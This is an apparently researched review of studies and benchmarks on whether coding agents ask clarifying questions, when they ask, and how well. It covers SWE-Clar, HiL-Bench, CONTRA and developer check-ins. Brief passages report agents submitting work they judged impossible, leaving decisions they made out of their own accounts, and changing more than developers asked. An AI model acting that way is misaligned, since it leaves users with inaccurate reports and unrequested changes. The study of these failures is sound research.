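Someone on the online shop's team could have told the agent about the plans for `parse_date` or `send_mail` in one sentence. Researchers have estimated how much such answers help by hiding part of a task and letting the agent ask about it. In the most detailed test, asking recovered between half and two-thirds of the performance lost to the missing information. The most direct comparison of workflows supports asking before coding starts, though it used only two small, cheap models.

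### How the experiments work

A task is underspecified if its description leaves out something the agent needs to do it correctly. To measure what a question is worth, researchers create such tasks on purpose:

1. They take a task that has a full description and a set of tests.
2. They give the agent a shorter description that leaves out important details.
3. They give the full description to a simulated user, a language model that plays the person who requested the work and answers the agent's questions.
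4. They compare the agent's pass rate in three conditions: the short description with no questions, the short description with questions, and the full description.

Suppose an agent passes 20% of the tasks without asking, 50% after asking and 60% with the full description. The missing details lower its pass rate by 40 percentage points, and asking recovers 30 of them, or (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 75% of the gap. The agent still fails 40% of the tasks when it has the full description, and more questions would probably not help with those.

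### Ambig-SWE, the first test on repository issues

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, were the first to run this kind of test on issues from real repositories. They had GPT-4o reduce each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to a vague summary. GPT-4o also played the user, and was given the original issue, the developers' discussion of it and the names of the files that needed changing. It replied "I don't have that information" when these didn't contain the answer.

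One summary mentioned only that a method failed when it received bytes, a raw form of data, in Python 3. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which one, and the simulated user named `Header.fromstring`.

All six models solved significantly more issues when they could ask, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full descriptions, while Deepseek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These last three figures compare total scores, so they don't measure how much of the gap asking closed. An agent that solved 40% of issues with or without asking, and 50% with full descriptions, would reach 80% by this measure even though asking hadn't helped it.

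Solving an issue depended on more than how much information a model got from the user. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount by the study's measure, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Asking more questions didn't necessarily get more information. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 questions per issue and Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, yet they learned about the same amount. The Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there.

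Some models asked which files to change, though an agent can usually work this out for itself. Deepseek-v2 solved 13.2% of the issues where it got this information and 4.6% of the others. For Sonnet 4, the figures were 67.2% and 60.8%. Newer models seem to need this kind of help less, but the agents chose when to ask, so the issues in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

These results are mainly of historical interest, since all six models date from 2024 or 2025. Asking may also help less in practice than it did in the experiment. The summaries were usually vaguer than the vague issues people write, which more often include code or an error message. The researchers also told the agents that the user was holding back details and that they should ask for them. The next section covers whether agents notice this for themselves.

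### SWE-Clar, a test with current models

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 tasks in which the agent builds new software for a client. The tasks come from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and each client paid at least $4,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from recorded conversations between clients and freelancers, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the resulting tasks.

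The agent starts with an incomplete request and some files. It can question a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, until it decides it has enough information. A second copy of Luna, the supervisor, checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it. After the conversation, the agent builds the software without further contact. It passes the task only if the software passes every test.

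Li and colleagues ran all three conditions with two of the models. The table also gives the share of individual requirements that the software met. Each task had about five requirements.

| Model and measure | No client contact | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
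| GLM-5.3 Flash, requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

For Luna, the gap in tasks passed was 69 points (75 − 6), and asking recovered 43 of them (49 − 6), or 62.3%. For GLM-5.3 Flash, asking recovered 34 of 66 points, or 51.5%. These shares are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Luna's gain from asking is 33 to 53 points.

Asking looks more effective when results are scored by individual requirement instead of by whole task. By that measure, asking closed 81% of the gap for Luna and 76% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The agents got most requirements right after asking, but one mistake was enough to fail a task.

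The scores without client contact probably make guessing look worse than it is. The tests require particular names for the software's inputs and outputs, and the agent may be able to learn some of these only from the client. A program that worked well but had a field named `total` when the client wanted `amount` would fail, although a developer could fix it in a minute.

All nine models were allowed to ask questions while doing the tasks. Afterwards, a separate copy of each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. Its answers show how well the agent had understood the requirements, regardless of what it built. The costs cover only the coding agent.

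| Model | Tasks passed | Score on questions about requirements | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
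| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

Models that understood the requirements better also tended to pass more tasks. But Luna, one of the two cheapest models, passed 75% when it had the complete requirements, compared with 67% for GPT-6 Astra after asking. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that a good description can help about as much as using a far more expensive model.

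### Agents stop asking too soon

Agents in SWE-Clar ended the conversation when the client had fully stated, on average, only 33.6% to 53.7% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. The rest were still partly or wholly undisclosed, although the agents could have kept asking.

The client's rules explain some of this. The client answers the question the agent asks and doesn't volunteer unrelated requirements. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the client tells it to pick a topic first. The agent therefore has to think of each topic itself. For example, if it never asks what a search should return when nothing matches, it won't learn the client's requirement.

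An agent can meet some requirements it wasn't told about by working them out from the files or guessing correctly. Luna's software met 82.7% of all requirements even though the client had left many of them unstated.

Misunderstanding was a smaller problem than failing to ask. When the client had fully stated a requirement, the models later gave a wrong answer about it only 2.8% to 6.4% of the time and an incomplete one 2.4% to 14.9% of the time. Agents also sometimes understood a requirement and then broke it. In one task, Luna correctly explained that its program should report an error for badly formed historical data. But the program converted its input to a list before checking it, which turned one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list, so no error appeared.

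### Is it better to ask before or during the work?

Li and colleagues also compared two workflows on the same 100 tasks. In one, the agent asked all its questions before writing any code, as in the main experiment. In the other, it could switch between asking and coding.

| Model and measure | Questions before coding | Questions during coding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 49% | 26% |
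| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 39% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, score on questions about requirements | 71.8% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, score on questions about requirements | 73.2% | 50.9% |

Luna passed 30 tasks when it asked first that it failed when it could ask throughout, and the reverse happened on 7 tasks. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the counts were 29 and 3. These differences are much too lopsided to be chance. Asking during the work still beat not asking at all. Without asking, the two models passed 6% and 5% of tasks, respectively.

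The result is surprising, because an agent that could ask at any time could have asked everything at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that new answers kept changing what the agent had understood and decided, until it confused assumptions it had dropped with the current requirements. The lower scores on questions about requirements fit this explanation.

The results would also fit a simpler explanation. An agent that can ask later may start coding sooner and ask less overall, or ask only about the part it is working on. Comparing how many requirements the client had disclosed in each workflow would help settle which explanation is right.

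The experiment used one harness and two models, one that had passed the fewest tasks and one that had tied for second fewest. Stronger models may keep better track of changing requirements, just as some models kept more of their instructions through compaction. The tasks also involved building new software, so the results are weaker evidence about maintenance, where an agent may have to read a lot of code before it knows what to ask.

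Agents also appear to struggle when requirements arrive gradually, even with no questions involved. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents 26 tasks in which new requirements arrived over 5 to 15 rounds, and each agent had to build on its own earlier code. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher on single rounds that started from correct code than on the whole series. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, since one failed round ended the series, but it also suggests that an agent that starts coding early and revises later has a harder job.

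#### What a late answer is worth

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing without relying on agents to ask. They removed one piece of information from each task, then supplied it in a message at a set point in the work. They used three older models, including GPT-5.2, on 18 versions of programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

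| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way through | 50% | 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: what to deliver | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Constraint: a rule or limit | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Input: which data to use | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Context: background knowledge | 75% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 67% |

Getting an answer about goals, constraints or inputs 10% of the way through the work helped about as much as having the information from the start. Later answers generally helped less, partly because the agent had already taken unnecessary actions, an average of 0.7 by the 10% point and 10.4 by the 90% point.

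On these programming tasks, answers given 70% and 90% of the way through still beat no answer for all four kinds of information, although according to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. That claim fits some results from another benchmark, where agents used online tools. There, an answer about which data to use lowered the success rate from 33% to 25% when it was given 90% of the way through.

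The programming figures are rough. Each row covers only 12 to 31 combinations of task and model. In the context row, agents did worse with the information from the start than without it, which makes little sense. Some tasks took a single action, so all five timings were equivalent for those tasks.

A late answer therefore doesn't seem harmful in itself, at least in programming. Gulati and colleagues supplied exactly the missing text, once, whereas the agents in SWE-Clar had to come up with their own questions and take in one answer after another while their code changed. This may be why the SWE-Clar agents did so badly when they could ask during the work.

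#### What early questions miss

Asking early can't reveal what the client hasn't decided yet. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, on average, 69.2% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. The simulated client, by contrast, had every requirement from the start, and the requirements never changed.

In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had six models question simulated users about 341 games, small apps and websites before any coding began. Asking improved both the written requirements and the software that models then built from them. But some of the users changed their minds, and their new requirements often appeared only in the later rounds of questions, so an agent that stopped asking early would have missed them.

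### What if feedback continues throughout?

Many developers look at what the agent has made and then tell it what to change, instead of writing complete requirements or answering a list of questions.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks built around this habit. The simulated user starts with a brief request, looks through the agent's files after each version, and reveals further requirements one at a time. It is modelled on the most common type of user in a large collection of real sessions, an experienced developer who writes short messages and cares about exact details.

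Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with full instructions at the start and 26.7% when the requirements came in stages. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Giving the requirements in stages also multiplied the cost per task by 2.3 for Opus and 3.5 for GPT-5.5.

When the researchers analysed 287 failed runs, forgotten requirements made up about a third of the causes they identified, and programming errors another third. In about 12% of cases, the simulated user had never mentioned a requirement that the agent needed, so the agent wasn't to blame.

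Revealing requirements one at a time seems to explain only part of the drop. With a simpler simulated user that gave the requirements more freely, Opus 4.8 still solved 29.3% of the tasks, compared with 50.7% with full instructions. Perhaps the simulated user lost some exact details when it paraphrased the requirements.

SWE-INTERACT has no condition in which the agent gets only the brief request and no further contact. It therefore shows how much worse agents do when requirements are revealed gradually, but not how much the feedback helped.

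Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to real conversations in *SWE-Together*. They rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. The simulated user begins with the real user's first message. After each of the agent's turns, it speaks only if the agent's work gives it a reason to raise something the real user had raised.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of these tasks and needed an average of 1.38 corrections. MiniMax-2.7, the weakest of seven models, passed 40% and needed 2.17. Better agents needed less correction, but these tests also had no condition without feedback, so we can't tell how much the corrections helped. Opus's higher score doesn't mean that this kind of feedback works better than the kind in SWE-INTERACT, because the tasks and grading differed. The researchers kept fewer than 1% of the recorded sessions, choosing those with clear goals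 and checkable results.

The strongest case for continued feedback comes from *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks. A simulated user might begin with a vague complaint or blame the wrong part of the program. No agent fixed more than 31.9% of the bugs in its first turn, but GPT-6 Astra had fixed 81.9% by its eighth.

Some of this improvement may come from having more attempts. The researchers also ran the hidden tests after every turn, and the simulated user used the results to decide what to mention next. Real users usually don't have this advantage and may not notice that anything is still wrong.

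These results are compatible with SWE-Clar's finding on timing. Asking first helps an agent avoid building the wrong thing, and feedback on a finished attempt can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to ask about.

### What do simulated users leave out?

Simulated users can be hard to tell from real ones. For SWE-Together, four people compared pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and tried to identify the real user. They picked the simulated user 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

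Simulated users can sound real and still be easier for an agent to work with than people are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same customer service requests to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to be more cooperative and to give more details at once. A person might write only that they need help with a return under the name Sarah, while a simulated user would add an email address, an order number and a date.

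Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to programming. For example, the client in SWE-Clar had instructions not to volunteer details. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from four countries, also in customer service. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones, so researchers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount.

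The results also depend on which model plays the user. In SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. That difference is larger than the difference between many of the coding models in these experiments.

Real people also give wrong answers, but SWE-Clar used a supervisor that corrected many of its client's wrong answers. The supervisor sent back the client's replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, and 46% of these replies went from wrong to right, which is about 6% of all the questions. A real client has no such supervisor, and may not know the answer or may take until the next morning to reply. SWE-Together counts corrections, and UserSWE gives agents lower scores for using more turns, but neither measures how much of a person's time answering would take.

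The hidden facts in these experiments are also easier to ask about than much of what developers know, because somebody had already put them into words and the simulated user was given the text.

But real colleagues also volunteer information. Suppose the agent in the `parse_date` example asks which date formats the shop should accept. A client following SWE-Clar's rules would list only the formats. A developer who had been at Monday's meeting might add that the team is about to delete the function.

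## Do agents notice when they lack information they need?

Being able to ask questions helps an agent only if it realises that something is missing. Ambig-SWE told agents that the user was holding back details, but in ordinary work nobody tells them this. In tests from the first half of 2026, agents usually missed such gaps or guessed. The best models of late 2026 do far better, at least when the request or the files contain some clue.

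Suppose a developer asks an agent to email the online shop's customers when their parcels are late, without saying how late a parcel has to be. To get this right, the agent needs three abilities:

1. **Noticing the gap.** An agent that doesn't see that "late" needs a definition will pick a number, such as two days, and carry on.
2. **Judging whether the files can fill it.** A settings file may already define a late parcel, and then a question would waste the developer's time. But if the agent finds a two-day limit meant for refunds and uses that, it has made a guess without realising it.
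3. **Asking a question that gets the answer.** "After how many days should we email the customer?" will probably get a number. "Are there any other requirements?" may just get a "no".

### How HiL-Bench plants gaps

HiL-Bench, a benchmark from Scale AI, tests all three abilities together. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, describe building it from 300 well-specified tasks. Half are programming tasks in real projects, and in the other half the agent answers a question about a database by writing an SQL query. Experts then planted 1,131 gaps, three to five per task, by altering the request or the material the agent works with.

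| Kind of gap | Share | Programming example | Database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | The program needs a fallback value for input it can't read, but nothing gives the value | The agent must count "quick pit stops", but nothing says how quick |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | The program must treat part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it or converting it | "Countries in the Middle East" can cover different countries |
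| Contradiction | 22% | One source gives administrators a special privilege and another denies it | The request is about northern California but names schools in the south |

Each gap had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution, and concern something a reasonable engineer would think about. It also had to have one exact answer that didn't appear anywhere in the agent's environment and wasn't easy to guess, which ruled out common defaults such as three retries. Filling one gap couldn't reveal the answer to another. Each task went through five or six rounds of human review.

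The researchers also checked the tasks by running models on them. They required that models pass no more than 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, which showed that the models couldn't work around the missing information. When given all of that information, at least one model had to pass close to 90% of the time.

During a test, the agent can send questions to a simulated colleague. A language model compares each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets a planted gap, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise, it gets the reply "irrelevant question".

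### How much did the gaps cost?

Each model had three attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded, a measure called pass@3. The table compares pass@3 when the agent was given all the information and when it had to decide whether to ask.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, agent decides | Programming, full information | Programming, agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
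| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops make the agents look worse at finding gaps than they are, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. In the database tasks, which had about four gaps each, Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61.2% of the gaps. If it had that chance of finding each gap independently, it would find all four in 14% of attempts (0.612⁴). With three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual score of 39.3%.

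In the programming tasks, no model in the table asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know enough general engineering practice to have a plausible default for almost any missing detail. A company's own business terms are more obviously unfamiliar. This explanation makes sense, but the researchers didn't test it.

### Ask-F1, a score for asking well

An agent could find nearly every gap by asking about everything, so the researchers also score its questions. Recall is the share of a task's gaps that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of its questions that targeted a gap. Ask-F1 combines them:

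Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.128 / 0.88, or 14.5%, while the ordinary average of the two is 44%. Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent that finds most of the gaps still scores low if most of its questions don't find any.

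The table shows the scores on the database tasks.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

GPT-5.3-Codex asked too few questions, only 1.0 per task. Gemini asked 6.6, but nearly two-thirds of them didn't address a real gap in its information. Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although in practice a missed gap can do more harm than a needless question. A needless question might take a minute of somebody's time, while a missed gap might waste an afternoon or break something a customer relies on.

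### Three ways of failing

The researchers had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. Each company's models tended to fail in their own way.

The GPT models mostly didn't notice that they lacked information and instead worked from a false belief. In one database task, GPT-5.4 took "stable economic conditions" to mean a column called `economic_resilience` and used it in its query, even though the notes stated explicitly that the column didn't exist in the live database.

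Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, which doesn't fit neatly into the three abilities above. In one case, it reasoned that the task was impossible, then submitted an empty result.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the research, reports that this happened in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", cases where an agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. But that figure is 9 of only 20 database attempts in which the agent had no way to ask. When it could ask, the count was 8 of 20.

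Gemini 3.1 Pro often detected that something was missing, but its questions were too broad. In the pit-stop task, for instance, a question such as "Can you explain the terms in this request?" would probably have counted as irrelevant, whereas "What is the longest time that counts as a quick pit stop?" would have been answered with the number.

### Agents need to look before they ask

Agents find few gaps by reading the request alone. Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the database requests and let it ask questions, but took away its tools for inspecting the tables, running queries and reading the business notes. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. It lost the least on contradictions, which often appear within the request itself. In the pit-stop task, an agent that hasn't seen the database might assume the data marks which stops were quick. It has to look to find out that no such label or time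 limit exists.

An agent can explore a project without changing it, so this need not conflict with the result from SWE-Clar, where agents did much better when they asked all their questions before coding. The agent can read the files and run the existing software first, then ask its questions, and then write code.

An agent may notice some gaps only while coding. For example, it may not think about the fallback value for unreadable input until it writes the code that reads the input. It therefore helps if the agent can still ask questions then, even if it asked most of them earlier. Nobody has yet used HiL-Bench to compare asking before coding with asking during coding.

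### Can instructions get agents to ask?

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial harnesses had not solved the problem. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of HiL-Bench tasks and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Both products have a built-in way to ask the user questions, but the agents seldom used it. In some cases the harness discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started coding.

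The researchers then added a separate question tool and written guidance on when and how to ask. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Telling Codex that it must ask and would fail otherwise raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording added only 0.9 questions for Claude Code.

Claude Code's pass rate rose by 22% when the researchers introduced a rule that implicit answers in the code weren't good enough. The rule replaced guidance that let an agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the code.

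HiL-Bench favours such a rule because none of the benchmark's planted gaps has an answer in the files. In an ordinary project, an agent with the same rule might ask how the team formats dates when forty existing functions show the answer. The rule makes the agent ask more questions, but doesn't make the agent better at judging which ones the files can answer.

### Can training teach agents to ask?

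Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also gained points equal to the fraction of gaps it had found, such as 0.75 for three out of four.

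They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested each on 30 unseen tasks of the same kind.

| Test tasks and measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Database, Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% |
| Database, pass@3 | 11% | 24% |
| Programming, Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% |
| Programming, pass@3 | 1% | 7% |

Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. Training only on database tasks raised Ask-F1 on programming tasks from 4% to about 12%. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than learning rules about databases.

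That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Every task in both sets had gaps, so a model that only learned to ask more often would also improve on both. Precision rose as well as recall, which suggests that the model learned more than to ask more often. A better test would include tasks with nothing missing, to see whether the trained model avoids unnecessary questions. There were also only 30 test tasks of each kind, so the gain in programming pass rate amounts to about two tasks.

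### How good are current models?

Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard had much higher scores by December 2026. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.00% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67% |
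| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.33% |

Scale Labs doesn't label this column, but the scores are almost certainly pass@3 on programming and database tasks combined. The leaderboard scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex match their combined pass@3 in the paper (9% and 4%), not their Ask-F1 (34% and 28%). The margins of error are consistent with a test on all 300 tasks, including the 100 that Scale keeps private.

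Some older models now score higher than they did in the paper. Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the original experiment, rose from 24% to 38.33%, so the testing conditions have probably changed. A fair comparison uses only scores from the current list, where the highest is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

Being good at programming, or even at questioning a client, doesn't guarantee a high score on HiL-Bench, where the agent has to realise in the middle of its work that it should ask. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.33% and GLM-5.3 scores 58.33%, although they passed similar shares of the tasks in SWE-Clar, where every agent began by interviewing the client.

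The new scores suggest that the leading models now find most of the planted gaps. By the same rough calculation as before, a model would need to find about 80% of the gaps to pass 80% of the tasks. But without current Ask-F1 figures, it isn't clear whether the newer models ask better questions or just more of them. Developers could also have trained models on the 200 public tasks, or on similar ones.

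### Choosing questions whose answers matter

An agent that lists everything a request leaves open will have far too many questions. It can choose among them by working out which answers would change the program.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask about missing information, using 419 short programming problems with one to three facts deleted from each. In one example, the program must output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. A model scores more for asking about a missing fact early. If only one fact is missing, asking about it in the first question earns full marks, and waiting until the third earns half.

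In tests of six models, more reasoning before answering improved the models' code but barely helped them spot ambiguities. Their questioning got much worse as the number of missing facts rose.

Several of the same researchers then developed a method for choosing questions, which Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, describe as follows:

1. A model lists possible questions over several rounds, with two plausible answers to each.
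2. It drops questions that don't concern what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. CONTRA runs all six on the same inputs, at least seven of them.
4. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. At least two of the three programs for an answer must agree on an output for it to count, so that one faulty program can't decide the matter.
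5. The agent asks the surviving questions one at a time, up to five, and skips any that an earlier answer has settled.

The two readings of "the square of A + B" give 25 and 7 when A = 2 and B = 3, so CONTRA would keep a question about which reading is meant. It would discard a question about what to name a variable.

The table shows results with GPT-5.5. In direct prompting, the model decides for itself whether to ask. ClarifyGPT is an older method that looks for disagreement between programs written from the same request.

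| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 59.3% | 15.1% | 24.1% | 62.5% |
| ClarifyGPT | 20.0% | 28.5% | 23.5% | 64.0% |
| CONTRA | 50.2% | 36.7% | 42.4% | 64.6% |

Direct prompting led to too few questions, and ClarifyGPT led to too many. ClarifyGPT can misclassify an ordinary programming error as an ambiguity, because an error also makes the programs it compares produce different outputs.

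CONTRA's first step found most of the missing facts after about four rounds of listing questions. This suggests that models can list the right questions when told to, and that much of the difficulty is choosing which to ask. But better questions hardly improved the finished programs, perhaps because the model had already guessed the usual interpretation in many of these small problems.

In a real repository, an agent can also make choices without telling anyone. Fang and colleagues built a CONTRA plugin for Claude Code that reviews the finished change and lists decisions the request had left open. On 40 small tasks, the plugin listed 262 decisions, 116 of which the agent had not mentioned in its own account. For example, an agent asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, might not mention that the new feature won't work with some older library versions that the project still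 allows.

#### Asking about what the user knows

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions help an agent fix a bug. They removed different kinds of information from real issue reports and measured which omissions were associated with failure. Error information, such as the exact message a program printed when it crashed, seemed to matter most, but the differences between kinds were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

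The researchers also looked at which questions a user could answer. For example, a user can share an error message but probably can't describe the order in which the program's internal components run. A question counted as answerable if the full issue report contained the answer but the shortened version didn't.

The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that were answerable, likely to help, specific to the issue and not already answered in it. A separate coding agent then tried to resolve 250 issues using the answers.

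| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered 75% of the loss [(36.8 − 22.4) / (41.6 − 22.4)], and GPT-5 recovered 69%. The difference was only three issues, so the main result is that CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. CLARITI asks its questions before anyone has explored the code, and it struggled with gaps that take a deep understanding of the code to notice.

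### What do needless questions cost?

Needless questions interrupt people, and a developer who gets too many may start answering carelessly or turn questions off. None of these experiments measured that effect, but they show that harnesses differ in how often they ask needless questions. Fang and colleagues gave 80 problems with no missing facts to Claude Code and OpenHands, both running Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code asked at least one question on 5% of them and OpenHands on 32.5%. On the problems with missing facts, OpenHands did only slightly better, asking for 8.4% of those facts compared with 6.3% for Claude Code.

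Bad questions might also make the agent's work worse. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a version of CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, the coding agent solved only 24.4% of the issues, barely more than with no questions. They conclude that useless exchanges clutter the context and cancel out the benefit of the good ones. But GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable about as rarely and still raised the rate to 29.6%, so something else about that CLARITI version's questions may explain the poor result.

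### Gaps that leave no clue

All these tests use gaps that an agent could in principle notice, because the request is vague or contradictory, or because a needed value doesn't exist. An agent asked to accept European dates has no such clue that the team has decided to delete `parse_date`. The request is clear, the function exists and works, and nothing suggests that the agent should consult anyone. The agent in the PRAXIS study was in a similar position when it broke two unwritten contracts without ever looking for them.

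CONTRA would probably discard the one question that could have helped, which is whether the new code should use `parse_date` or the outside library. The shop would parse "3/4/2027" as the same date with either one, so the two answers would lead to identical outputs and the question would fail the test.

An agent could instead ask a fixed question before every larger task, such as "Is anyone planning to change the code I'm about to build on?" It wouldn't first have to notice that it lacks information. The answer would usually be no, and nobody has measured whether the occasional yes would be worth the interruptions.

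## Which check-ins during the work change what an agent does?

A check-in can catch a mistake that the agent hasn't detected. For example, a developer who was at Monday's meeting would object to a plan to extend `parse_date`. Developers reject plans far more often than they refuse permission for single actions, and agents mostly follow developers' changes to a plan. Nobody has yet measured how much this improves the finished software.

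### What each check-in shows

| Check-in | What the person sees | What the person can correct | In the `parse_date` example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | One action, such as a command or an edit | That action | An edit to the file that contains `parse_date` |
| Plan approval | The intended approach, before any edits | The whole approach | "Extend `parse_date` and use it in two more places" |
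| Question from the agent | Something the agent knows it is unsure about | That point, plus anything the person volunteers | "Which date formats should the shop accept?" |
| Interruption | Whatever the agent is doing, if somebody is watching | Anything, though some work is already done | A stream of searches, edits and test results |

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of edits give the person the most information, but most prompts in current products show only a raw, one-line command. Such a command may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

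Refusing a single action also tells the agent little about what to do instead. If a developer refuses an edit to `parse_date`, the agent may write a wrapper around the function and build on that. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, which recommends that tools let users say whether they are rejecting one action or the entire approach.

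Most problems that lead developers to intervene concern the agent's approach. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% said they had intervened because of a risky or destructive command, the problem that permission prompts show most directly.

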